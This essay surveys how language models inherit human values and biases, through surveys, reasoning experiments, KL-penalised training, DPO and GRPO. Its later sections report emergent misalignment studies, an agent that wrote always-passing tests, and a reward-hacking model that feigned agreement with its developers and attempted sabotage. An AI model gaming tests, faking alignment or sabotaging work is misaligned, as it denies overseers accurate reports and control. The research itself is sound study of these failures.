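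Three other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Leaving out ties, they preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The tasks were essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

The models could have written better entries. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to try hard, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a smaller improvement. Tying success to a harmful cause made the writing worse, so the sponsor did affect the models' output. But the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop in quality may reflect training against harmful requests.

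A conscientious translator also does equally good work for a charity she loves and one she finds dull, so steady effort is compatible with having values, and it is what most customers want. The experiment is evidence against the narrower idea that the fitted utilities are goals a model tries to advance whenever it can. The utilities may still guide some decisions. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. If this pattern holds, a biased ranking would matter more in an AI system that recommends where aid should go than in one that writes the grant proposal.

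### What surveys show about each kind of inheritance

Researchers can get some evidence of whether a model represents a value by combining surveys with measurements of its internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict an outcome's utility from the network's activity as it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, these predictions matched the model's choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. This suggests that the network encodes how the model ranks outcomes, though that information could be part of a representation of what people want.

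Surveying a model that has been assigned a character tests whether it *can* express a value. Mazeika and colleagues told one Llama model to answer as various American politicians. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its rankings as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Researchers have to compare such portrayals with real people's answers to learn whether they are accurate, and the country experiments show that the match can be poor.

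Surveys are most useful for finding out what a model says by default. Researchers should trust an answer only if it stays the same when the wording, order or language changes, and when a neutral option is added where one makes sense. Even a consistent answer could come from post-training, so researchers also need the base model's answers to the same questions.

Surveys provide almost no evidence about whether a model acts on a value it expresses when doing so requires giving something up. GPT-4o gave up nothing when it chose one country's lives over another's, or when it chose neither.

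## Psychological experiments on how models reason

Opinion surveys show which answers a model favours. Psychological experiments can show more about how it reaches an answer, because psychologists have spent decades designing problems on which people make predictable mistakes. If models learned their way of reasoning from people, they should make many of the same mistakes. These mistakes also matter for values, since a system learning from people may mistake their errors for what they want.

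### The bat and the ball

In the best-known of these problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is five cents. Many people answer ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20.

A model could resemble people in its answers, its errors or the process behind them. In the bat-and-ball problem, the correct answer of five cents is weak evidence of human influence, because any competent solver gives it. The wrong answer of ten cents is better evidence, because people converge on that one mistake out of many possible ones. But the same mistake can have different causes. A person usually makes it by subtracting when she should set up an equation. A model might do something similar, or it might have been trained on web articles about human irrationality, which print both answers.

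To reduce that risk, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) used 150 new versions of this problem and two similar ones. An earlier paper, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), includes one such rewrite. A rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but OpenAI's GPT-3 answered $160.

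Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave their versions to 455 people and ten OpenAI models. These are the results for people and three of the models:

| | Correct | The tempting mistake | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that no person would give. GPT-1, for example, answered a question about a length of time with "a lot". The tempting mistake became common only as models grew large enough to follow the question, then largely disappeared with ChatGPT.

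GPT-3-davinci-003 made the mistake more often than people did. In opinion surveys, the same model usually put nearly all its probability on one answer. If it also tended to give the most common human answer here, it would make a mistake that 55% of people make much more than 55% of the time. The phrase "more than", which misleads people, also seemed to mislead the model. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed it from the price problems, the model solved all of them, though the change also makes the problems easier.

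Hagendorff and colleagues also asked questions with a false assumption built in, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, which was actually Noah's. GPT-3-davinci-003 made this kind of mistake on 72% of the questions. Ignorance doesn't explain the mistakes, because the researchers counted one only if the model could give the relevant fact when asked directly.

ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, which helps. When the researchers told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its share of correct answers rose from 5% to 28%. But ChatGPT-4 still solved 88% of the problems when they told it to give only a short answer, down from 95%. Practice may explain much of the rest of ChatGPT's advantage. With 30 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 78% of the price problems, up from none. OpenAI hasn't published enough about ChatGPT's training to show whether it had similar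 practice.

### Errors that people don't make

Current models make fewer human-like mistakes than earlier ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic tests on the latest commercial models and did not find the errors that earlier studies had reported. The paper also describes an older study in which many of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were unlike human mistakes. Sometimes the model reasoned correctly but gave the wrong answer, or reasoned incorrectly but gave the right one.

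Models can avoid a common human mistake even when they are meant to answer as particular people would. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models as such "digital twins", including on a probability matching task. If a light is green 70% of the time and red the rest, many people guess green about 70% of the time, which makes them right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always guessing green would make them right 70% of the time. Only 30% of people chose the better strategy, but every model did.

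People also tend to continue with a plan because they have already paid for it. But past spending made all but one of the models less inclined to continue. These models' designers wanted them to answer as people do, so the result suggests that the models can't easily reproduce human mistakes on request.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found a similar pattern. It used a score that is positive when a model's answers shift as people's do and negative when they shift the opposite way. Every model's average was negative, between −0.23 and −0.10. The exception was anchoring, where the models, like people, tended to move their estimates towards a number they had been given beforehand.

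Other human errors persisted in models at least until recently. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), models generally did better than people on tests of bias, but GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, both now old, still struggled with belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

Avoiding human biases doesn't always make a reasoner better. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people's shortcuts work well in many situations, and that a developer who removes a bias has to choose what replaces it. One danger is overcorrection. For example, a manager who never abandons a project would not become wiser by abandoning every project as soon as it has cost money.

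### Risk and loss

Economists use choices between gambles to measure attitudes to risk. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people depart from choosing the highest average payoff. One of its main claims is that losses weigh more than gains of the same size, by a factor called λ. If we ignore the theory's other adjustments, someone with a λ of 2 who could lose $100 on a coin toss would accept the bet only if she could win more than $200.

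*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated λ at between 0.88 and 1.59 for nine models, compared with about 2 for people. By the same simplified calculation, these models would accept the bet once the possible win reached $88 to $159, depending on the model. Prospect theory was still the best fit for eight of the nine models, partly because models preferred a sure payment to a gamble with the same average payoff, as people often do. The models therefore showed some of people's caution about risk but little of their extra dislike of losses.

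Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, places more emphasis on the resemblance. Across a range of risky scenarios, he found that prospect theory often anticipated models' choices, including those of models that reason before answering. Context also explained much of the variation, and he suggests that the language of a scenario conveys an attitude to risk. A prompt about a desperate general could then lead a model to gamble because desperate generals in books do. The two findings are compatible, because a model can have little loss aversion of its own and still copy the risk-taking that people associate with a certain kind of story.

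Estimates of λ also depend on the gambles a researcher uses. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that when every possible outcome is a loss, the standard method can estimate only the product of λ and a measure of how decisively the model chooses. A model with a λ of 2 and a decisiveness of 1 looks the same as one with a λ of 1 and a decisiveness of 2. Models often choose very consistently, so a careless researcher could mistake that consistency for loss aversion.

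A model can share the direction of a human attitude but get its strength wrong. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that two models were more risk-averse than the people whose choices they were supposed to predict. Their predictions were worse in Chinese than in English. Few of these results match how a typical person or a perfectly rational investor would behave.

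### Centaur and the limits of prediction

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model fine-tuned to reproduce human choices. The training data were transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. A typical transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and which key she pressed each time. The training penalised Centaur only for failing to predict the key presses.

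The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average prediction loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person actually made, while the psychologists' models gave it about 57%. Llama without the extra training gave it about 56%, so pretraining had already taught Llama enough to predict people's choices nearly as well as the psychologists' models did.

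Centaur also did well on experiments it hadn't trained on. Its training data included a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still predicted people's choices when the story was about magic carpets. It beat plain Llama on logic problems, a subject the researchers had kept out of the training data. When it had to make all the choices itself, it explored uncertain options about as much as people do.

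In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) suspected that Centaur was relying on patterns in the key presses. They removed the instructions from four tasks, and Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they left only the key presses, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two.

Suppose that a participant presses J nine times out of ten. A predictor that always gives J a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 0.33, which is lower than Centaur's overall average, even though it has learned only her habit of pressing J and nothing about the task or how she thinks.

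Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, and Centaur's predictions did not follow it. This is weaker evidence against Centaur, because if the transcript shows a person pressing other keys, a good predictor should not expect her to follow the order. Centaur did predict significantly better with the original instructions, so it makes some use of them.

Centaur differs more from people on tests outside its usual range. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall as many as 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh add that Centaur recalled either a whole list or none of it. A person is more likely to forget a few digits. Centaur can look back at every digit in its prompt, so it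 doesn't need a memory like ours. Bowers compares people and Centaur to an analogue and a digital clock, which can show the same time even though they work differently.

Centaur shows that a language model can learn to predict many human choices, including mistakes, when researchers train it to, but commercial assistants get no such training. The process inside Centaur may still be quite unlike a person's. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that Binz and colleagues first presented it as a unified model of human cognition but toned down that claim when they published.

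### Moral dilemmas

Some biases persist in models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models were more reluctant to act than people. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chat version of Llama 3.1. Some dilemmas set one person's interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. Others set a moral rule against a better overall outcome.

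People often judge harm caused by acting to be worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias, and the models had it more strongly than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

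The models also had a bias towards answering "no", which people lacked. This is easy to confuse with omission bias, because answering "no" to "Do you quit your job?" also means doing nothing. The researchers therefore also asked the question the other way round. A model that answers "no" 80% of the time to both "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" favours staying 80% of the time on one wording and 20% on the other. That averages 50%, so it has no omission bias. The models tested had both biases. In everyday dilemmas adapted from the website Reddit, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

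Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change the results of earlier studies of models' morality. Cheung and colleagues' finding is less exposed to this problem, since they varied the wording and repeated the work with two further groups of 474 and 491 people. However, they tested models from 2024, and current ones may differ.

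The wording of a question could lead such a model to advise someone against reporting a dishonest employer. This sensitivity to wording isn't a human value, and it may not be a stable value of any kind.

### Whether biases come from pretraining

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the chat version showed both biases strongly, but the base model and Centaur didn't. The researchers conclude that training for use as a chatbot probably caused the biases. This is especially plausible for the tendency to answer "no", which a model is unlikely to have copied from people because people don't have it.

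In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a wider range of biases. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the sets of example answers that developers had used to fine-tune each one. They trained each base model on each set three times, with different random settings. Similar biases among models with the same base would suggest that the biases come from pretraining, while similar biases among models trained on the same answers would suggest that they come from fine-tuning.

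The researchers measured 32 biases, mostly with tests from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025). Each test compares answers to two versions of a question, one neutral and one designed to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, for example, the neutral version asks a manager how much of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the amount will be more than 74%.

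Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same example answers. Itzhak and colleagues scored each grouping on a scale from −1 to 1, where a higher score means that models are closer to their own group than to the other. Grouping by base scored 0.104, by example answers 0.028, and at random 0.014. The pattern also appeared in fine-tuned versions of two other base models, Llama 2 and Mistral. But 0.104 is still a low score, so even the groups formed by base model overlapped a good deal.

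The base models showed little bias on the three measures the researchers examined most closely. On one test of belief bias, OLMo's score went from 0.04 before fine-tuning to −0.32 after its original fine-tuning, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency and fine-tuning brings it out. When they swapped the example answers, most of the models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model.

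This explanation largely reconciles the two studies. Cheung and colleagues showed that a bias can be absent before post-training and present after it. Itzhak and colleagues showed that the base model partly determines which biases appear, even if they aren't visible in it. But Itzhak and colleagues trained models only on example answers, while commercial chatbots also go through preference training, which may produce a habit of answering "no". Swapping preference data between base models would test this.

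Neither study shows that biases come from human writing. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text, so "pretraining" here includes every difference between the two base models. A better test would give the same set of example answers to two base models that differ only in their training text. Talkie and its web-trained twin would be good candidates.

### When only the result counts

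Reinforcement learning on tasks can move a model's reasoning further from the human reasoning it learned from, because the score usually depends on the result. Training makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including any that didn't help.

Suppose a model makes three attempts at the rice cooker problem. One writes the equation in clear English, another mixes abbreviations with two languages, and the third digresses before returning to the problem. If all three end with $80, they earn the same score. The score doesn't reward writing as a person would, and if the abbreviations lead to correct answers more often, training will favour them.

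The model's earlier training still pulls it towards ordinary language, but its reasoning can become strange. The Chinese company DeepSeek saw this in 2025 with R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without first giving it example answers. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy.

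A model's readable reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model can write a long argument without reasoning, and that what matters is whether the steps help it succeed. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) includes ways to check this, such as shuffling the sentences of a model's reasoning or cutting some of it off. If the model still answers correctly after the shuffling, its answer couldn't have depended on the order of the argument, even if the original looked logical to a reader.

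The direct comparison does not show that this kind of training made current models less prone to human error. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* matched reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families on 30 problems and measured the size of each bias, regardless of its direction. The reasoning models' average bias was 0.031 higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On gambles, one early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, resembled people more closely than the other model that Song and colleagues tested.

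The timing also counts against reinforcement learning on tasks as the reason models stopped making some human mistakes. ChatGPT-4 had nearly stopped making the bat-and-ball mistake by 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released o1-mini. This training has probably changed how models write their reasoning more than which human mistakes they make.

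## Experiments on how later training changes inherited values

When developers train a model on reward, they usually penalize it for moving away from the starting model, and the strength of that penalty affects how much the model keeps of what it learned from human text. Experiments on later training show that this also depends on which answers the rewards and examples distinguish.

### How reward and the starting model combine

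Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The developer chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and average over the answers the new model gives. The best possible solution gives each answer y the probability

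P_new(y) = P_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks whether she may keep a customer's accidental overpayment. The starting model answers "yes" 30% of the time and "no" the rest. If "yes" gets a reward of 1, "no" gets 0 and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of "yes" by e², or about 7.4. The new probability of "yes" is 0.3 × 7.4 / (0.3 × 7.4 + 0.7), or about 76%.

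Training stops at 76% because of the penalty for distance. The model's reward minus this penalty rises from 0.30 at 30% to 0.54 at 76%, then falls to 0.42 at 99% because the penalty grows more than the reward.

The table adds a second model, which says "yes" 70% of the time before the same training:

| β | Model that starts at 30% | Model that starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 95% |
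| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The two models still disagree about as much as they did before when the penalty is strong, but nobody could tell them apart by their answers when it is weak. Only the ratio of reward to β, which sets the penalty's strength, matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as a rule for updating beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best solution puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, however rare they were before. They point out that this happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

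Under the same formula, reward training adds fewer percentage points to the probability of a rare answer than to that of an answer the model gives half the time. With β at 5, the same reward advantage raises a 50% probability to 55%, but a 1% probability to only 1.2%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to models that agree with users' mistakes. If the base model gives its answer with high probability whatever the user believes, reward training has almost no sycophancy to amplify.

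*Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero, which removes the penalty, as Ettinger and colleagues did. The formula would then predict a complete loss of variety, but real training stops long before it reaches the best possible solution. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that a model learning from its own attempts tends to settle on a solution close to where it started, even though many others would score as well. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on someone else's answers can move it much further from that starting point.

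This offers only limited reassurance about training without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how well models kept their earlier knowledge and skills, but a model may keep those while its values change. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between distance from the starting model and loss of other skills was only 0.52. And if every high-scoring solution involves cheating, the one nearest the starting model does too. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a small β can push a real network to memorise a few correct answers and lose the base model's variety.

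### Example answers and preference pairs

If two answers earn the same reward, the formula does not change their relative probabilities, whatever the value of β. This helps explain why ordinary preference training changed models' stances so little in *Value Drifts*.

The researchers asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. The researchers compared two popular sets of example answers, neither designed to teach politics. In WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. In Alpaca, which a model wrote, 67% were supportive.

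After training on WildChat, a small Llama model gave neutral answers on immigration 38 percentage points more often, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca did not become more neutral, but it gave supportive answers 15 points more often. The stances therefore came largely from the model that had written each dataset's examples.

The researchers then trained on UltraFeedback, a standard set of preference pairs. Most changes were modest, but on climate change one method raised support by 27 points, more than Alpaca had on immigration. It is fair to say that preference training rarely changes stances, but a developer would be unwise to assume that it never does.

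To test stronger signals, the researchers had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs that favoured support raised a Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. Reversing the labels moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, which it had rarely expressed before. Reinforcement learning against a reward model, with the usual penalty, shifted the model's stance by no more than 2 points. When the researchers lowered β, the weight on that penalty, the stances shifted more, as the formula predicts.

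The reported results for DPO show the opposite, with smaller values of β keeping the model closer to its starting point. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but β also scales the size of DPO's updates during training. A short run with a small β might therefore end before reaching that point, though the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the result.

### Inheritance through the reward model

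The base model influences the result of later training through the starting probabilities. It can also influence the reward, because developers usually build a reward model by retraining a language model.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how the models ranked words related to what psychologists call agency (individual achievement and freedom) and communion (love, family and friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower.

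The Llama-based and Gemma-based models differed in degree, and neither family's answers rejected love. On average, the top ten answers of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while those of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words.

Other developers had built these models with varying methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed over the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, both models still differed from one built on Qwen, which favoured communion more than the Gemma model did.

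The same contrast appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any assistant training. This is good evidence that some leanings pass from pretraining into the reward. It is weaker evidence that those leanings came from human writing, because the two model families differ in design and data selection as well as in text. One-word answers are also weak evidence of how a model would act.

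Suppose two companies train the same starting model on the same prompts with a weak penalty (β close to zero), but one uses a Llama-based reward model and the other a Gemma-based one. Little of the starting model's own leaning would survive, but each finished model could acquire the leaning of the base model behind its reward model. Developers who want to remove an inherited value therefore have to look for it in the reward model as well as in the model they are training.

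### Undoing a preference

Liu and colleagues tested how easily further training can reverse a preference that earlier training created. They built 11 sets of opinion answers, in which the share from one group of Americans rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then compared five training paths, one that used SFT alone and four that followed it with DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an answer for scoring better than the model's other attempts at the same prompt.

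On questions that the training covered, all five paths exaggerated the majority's share, though the paths that ended in GRPO exaggerated it least. Having the model reason before answering brought its answers close to the proportions in the data. On questions that the training hadn't covered, the models still leaned towards the majority, but less strongly.

To study reversal, the researchers used SFT to give copies of one Llama model preferences that ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced set made every copy neutral, but DPO on a balanced set barely changed their preferences. Neutralising a strongly partisan copy with DPO required a clear majority of answers from the other party. Some training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore balance from some starting points with any of the 11 data mixtures.

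These differences follow from the methods' training objectives. SFT trains a model to match the proportions in its data, so balanced examples pull it towards an even split, whichever answer it favoured before. A balanced set of preference pairs favours each answer half the time, so neither answer has a reward advantage and the formula predicts no change.

According to the formula, if β is 0.1 and a model gives the Republican answer 99% of the time, DPO should need about 61% of the pairs to favour the Democratic answer to lower that rate to 50%. A larger β requires a larger majority.

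GRPO also has trouble teaching answers the model rarely gives, because it learns only from differences among the model's own attempts at a question. If a model gives the Democratic answer 1% of the time and makes eight attempts at each question, all eight answers will be Republican 92% of the time. Those attempts all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

Two models that give the same answers can also differ in how easily a prompt changes those answers. When Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer, models that had been neutral from the start changed their answers on 58% of the relevant questions. Models that had started partisan and later become neutral changed theirs on only 5 to 7%.

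Changing the models' parameters had a different effect. After three stages of training, a little more training on Republican answers changed an average of 83% of the Democratic answers from models that had started out Republican, but only 28% of those from models that had been Democratic throughout. These results come from one Llama model and one subject, party politics, but they suggest that a preference reversed by later training may be easy to bring back, which someone who checks only the finished model's answers could miss.

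### Compassion after helpfulness and coding training

Values can also fade when later training data never mentions them. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic documents. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general requests and answers from the Dolly dataset, and another on 5,000 coding examples. A Gemini model then scored all three models' answers to 30 English questions about situations that affect animals.

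The original scored 60%, the copy trained on coding 65%, and the copy trained on general helpfulness 36%. The difference between the original and the coding copy could be chance, but the drop after helpfulness training is too large to be chance. In one question, a landowner wants help with several hundred wild horses that are damaging his pasture. The helpfulness copy recommended culling and fencing and gave a budget. The coding copy also put culling first, but mentioned its ethical difficulties and described fertility control and adoption.

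Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training uses the same parts of the network as moral judgement, while coding mostly uses others, though they didn't measure this. A simpler possibility is that the helpfulness-trained model learned to answer the question and stop, as the examples in Dolly did. It may also have become worse in general, since it scored 22% on control questions, against 56% for the original and 78% for the coding copy. The researchers acknowledge this, along with Dolly's uneven quality.

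Reinforcement learning lowered scores more, with fewer examples. After GRPO on 1,500 prompts, the helpfulness copy scored 15% and the coding copy 30%. This can be consistent with the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning preserves more of what a model knew. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers without unrequested remarks about animals, training can remove those remarks even if the model stays close to its starting point. The two GRPO copies also had different reward models, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the subject of the training alone.

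*Helpfulness Hurts* also makes the broader claim that helpfulness training harms general moral reasoning, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In one run on 67 English questions, the coding copy led by 25.5 points. In a multilingual run that included English questions from the same test, it led on the English questions by only 2.8 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### Where the findings agree

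*Value Drifts* might suggest that training on example answers quickly overwrites a base model's views, while Christian and colleagues found leanings that survived training on tens of thousands of comparisons. The results probably differ because the data covered different topics. WildChat includes many answers about immigration, and each one pulls the model towards a particular stance. Preference pairs seldom involve a choice between love and freedom, so training on them puts little pressure on how a model ranks the two.

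The loss of compassion shows that a model can lose a value even when the later training data doesn't mention it. If an example answer about wild horses leaves out their suffering, a model trained on it learns to leave it out too, even though the writer took no position on animals. Coding examples don't teach this. An inherited value is therefore safest where later training neither contradicts it nor covers situations where people would expect the model to express it.

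Whether later training leaves enough of a model's inherited values in place depends partly on which tasks the training covers. Companies train assistants most heavily on the tasks they sell, so the values that bear on those tasks are the most exposed to change. A bookkeeping assistant could stop objecting to false expense claims after a single update, while keeping its base model's views on friendship through years of updates.

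### When narrow training changes broad conduct

Training a model on one subject can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws, written in reply to ordinary requests. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about matters unrelated to code (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

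The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect mostly disappeared when they presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course, so the implied motive of whoever wrote the code must have mattered.

Reinforcement learning can produce something similar without anyone supplying bad answers. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, as the agent in *K2-Horizon* did by writing tests that always passed. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported giving a pretrained model information about such tricks and then training it on coding tasks from the company's real training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, feign agreement with its developers' aims and attempt sabotage. Because the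 researchers had told the model about the tricks, the study shows what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often it does.

Safety training on ordinary chat made this model behave well in chat, but its misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but its other misconduct largely went away.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

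The persona selection account attributes these results to the characters a model has learned from human text. Someone who secretly writes dangerous code for a trusting customer is probably malicious in other ways, so training on that code makes the model more likely to play a malicious character. A teacher who shows students the same code isn't malicious, and neither is a programmer who exploits a loophole with permission. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes supporting research on a "toxic persona" feature, which is active when a model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Researchers could increase or reduce misalignment by adjusting this feature.

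On a rival account, which Nadaf calls accumulation, the spread is a side effect of how training adjusts a network. Some of the changes that help a model write flawed code also affect its other behaviour, even if the model infers nothing about the writer's character. A similar explanation could cover Anthropic's result, because a model given permission to cheat might learn to cheat only when it has permission.

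Nadaf tested the two accounts on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. He had the model read the same answers after one description of the speaker as reckless and another as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport. When he removed this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning on bad data, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

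He also found that a fixed amount of bad data did more harm when spread over four subjects. This fits the persona account, since bad advice about both medicine and money is stronger evidence of a bad adviser than bad advice about medicine alone.

The results favour the persona account, but several problems remain. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes the training affect behaviour beyond that task. In Nadaf's runs, the model trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers no more often than the one trained on the classroom version, so they didn't reproduce the difference in behaviour that defines the effect. He also took the pattern from an already post-trained model, so it's unclear whether the pattern came from pretraining.

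*Persona-Model Collapse* proposes that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. Such a model would behave badly partly because it could no longer play a good assistant well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that researchers have found several quick ways to realign these models, which suggests to me that the damage, if any, is usually shallow. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for the spread "contested" and notes that different kinds of fine-tuning can produce different kinds of misconduct.

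The most direct test of the link to human writing had mixed results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified features in four models that became stronger during harmful fine-tuning. Artificially strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on questions and answers that a program had derived from these human-written documents reliably made it misbehave, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not.

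A model can evidently train on text about a villain without starting to behave like one. The question-and-answer version differs because the assistant itself gives the villain's replies. This distinction also fits the finding by Tice and colleagues that pretraining on stories of badly behaved AI doesn't necessarily make the finished model behave worse. A model may learn what villains are like from human writing, but it seems to take a different kind of training to make the assistant act like one.

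## How traits pass from one model to the next

A model can pick up human values directly, from text that people wrote, or indirectly, from the output of an earlier model. The indirect route is already common, since developers such as the K2 Team train on large amounts of synthetic text. If new models keep learning from old ones, a human value has to pass through many rounds of copying, and each round can lose part of it or add a trait that no person put there.

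### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

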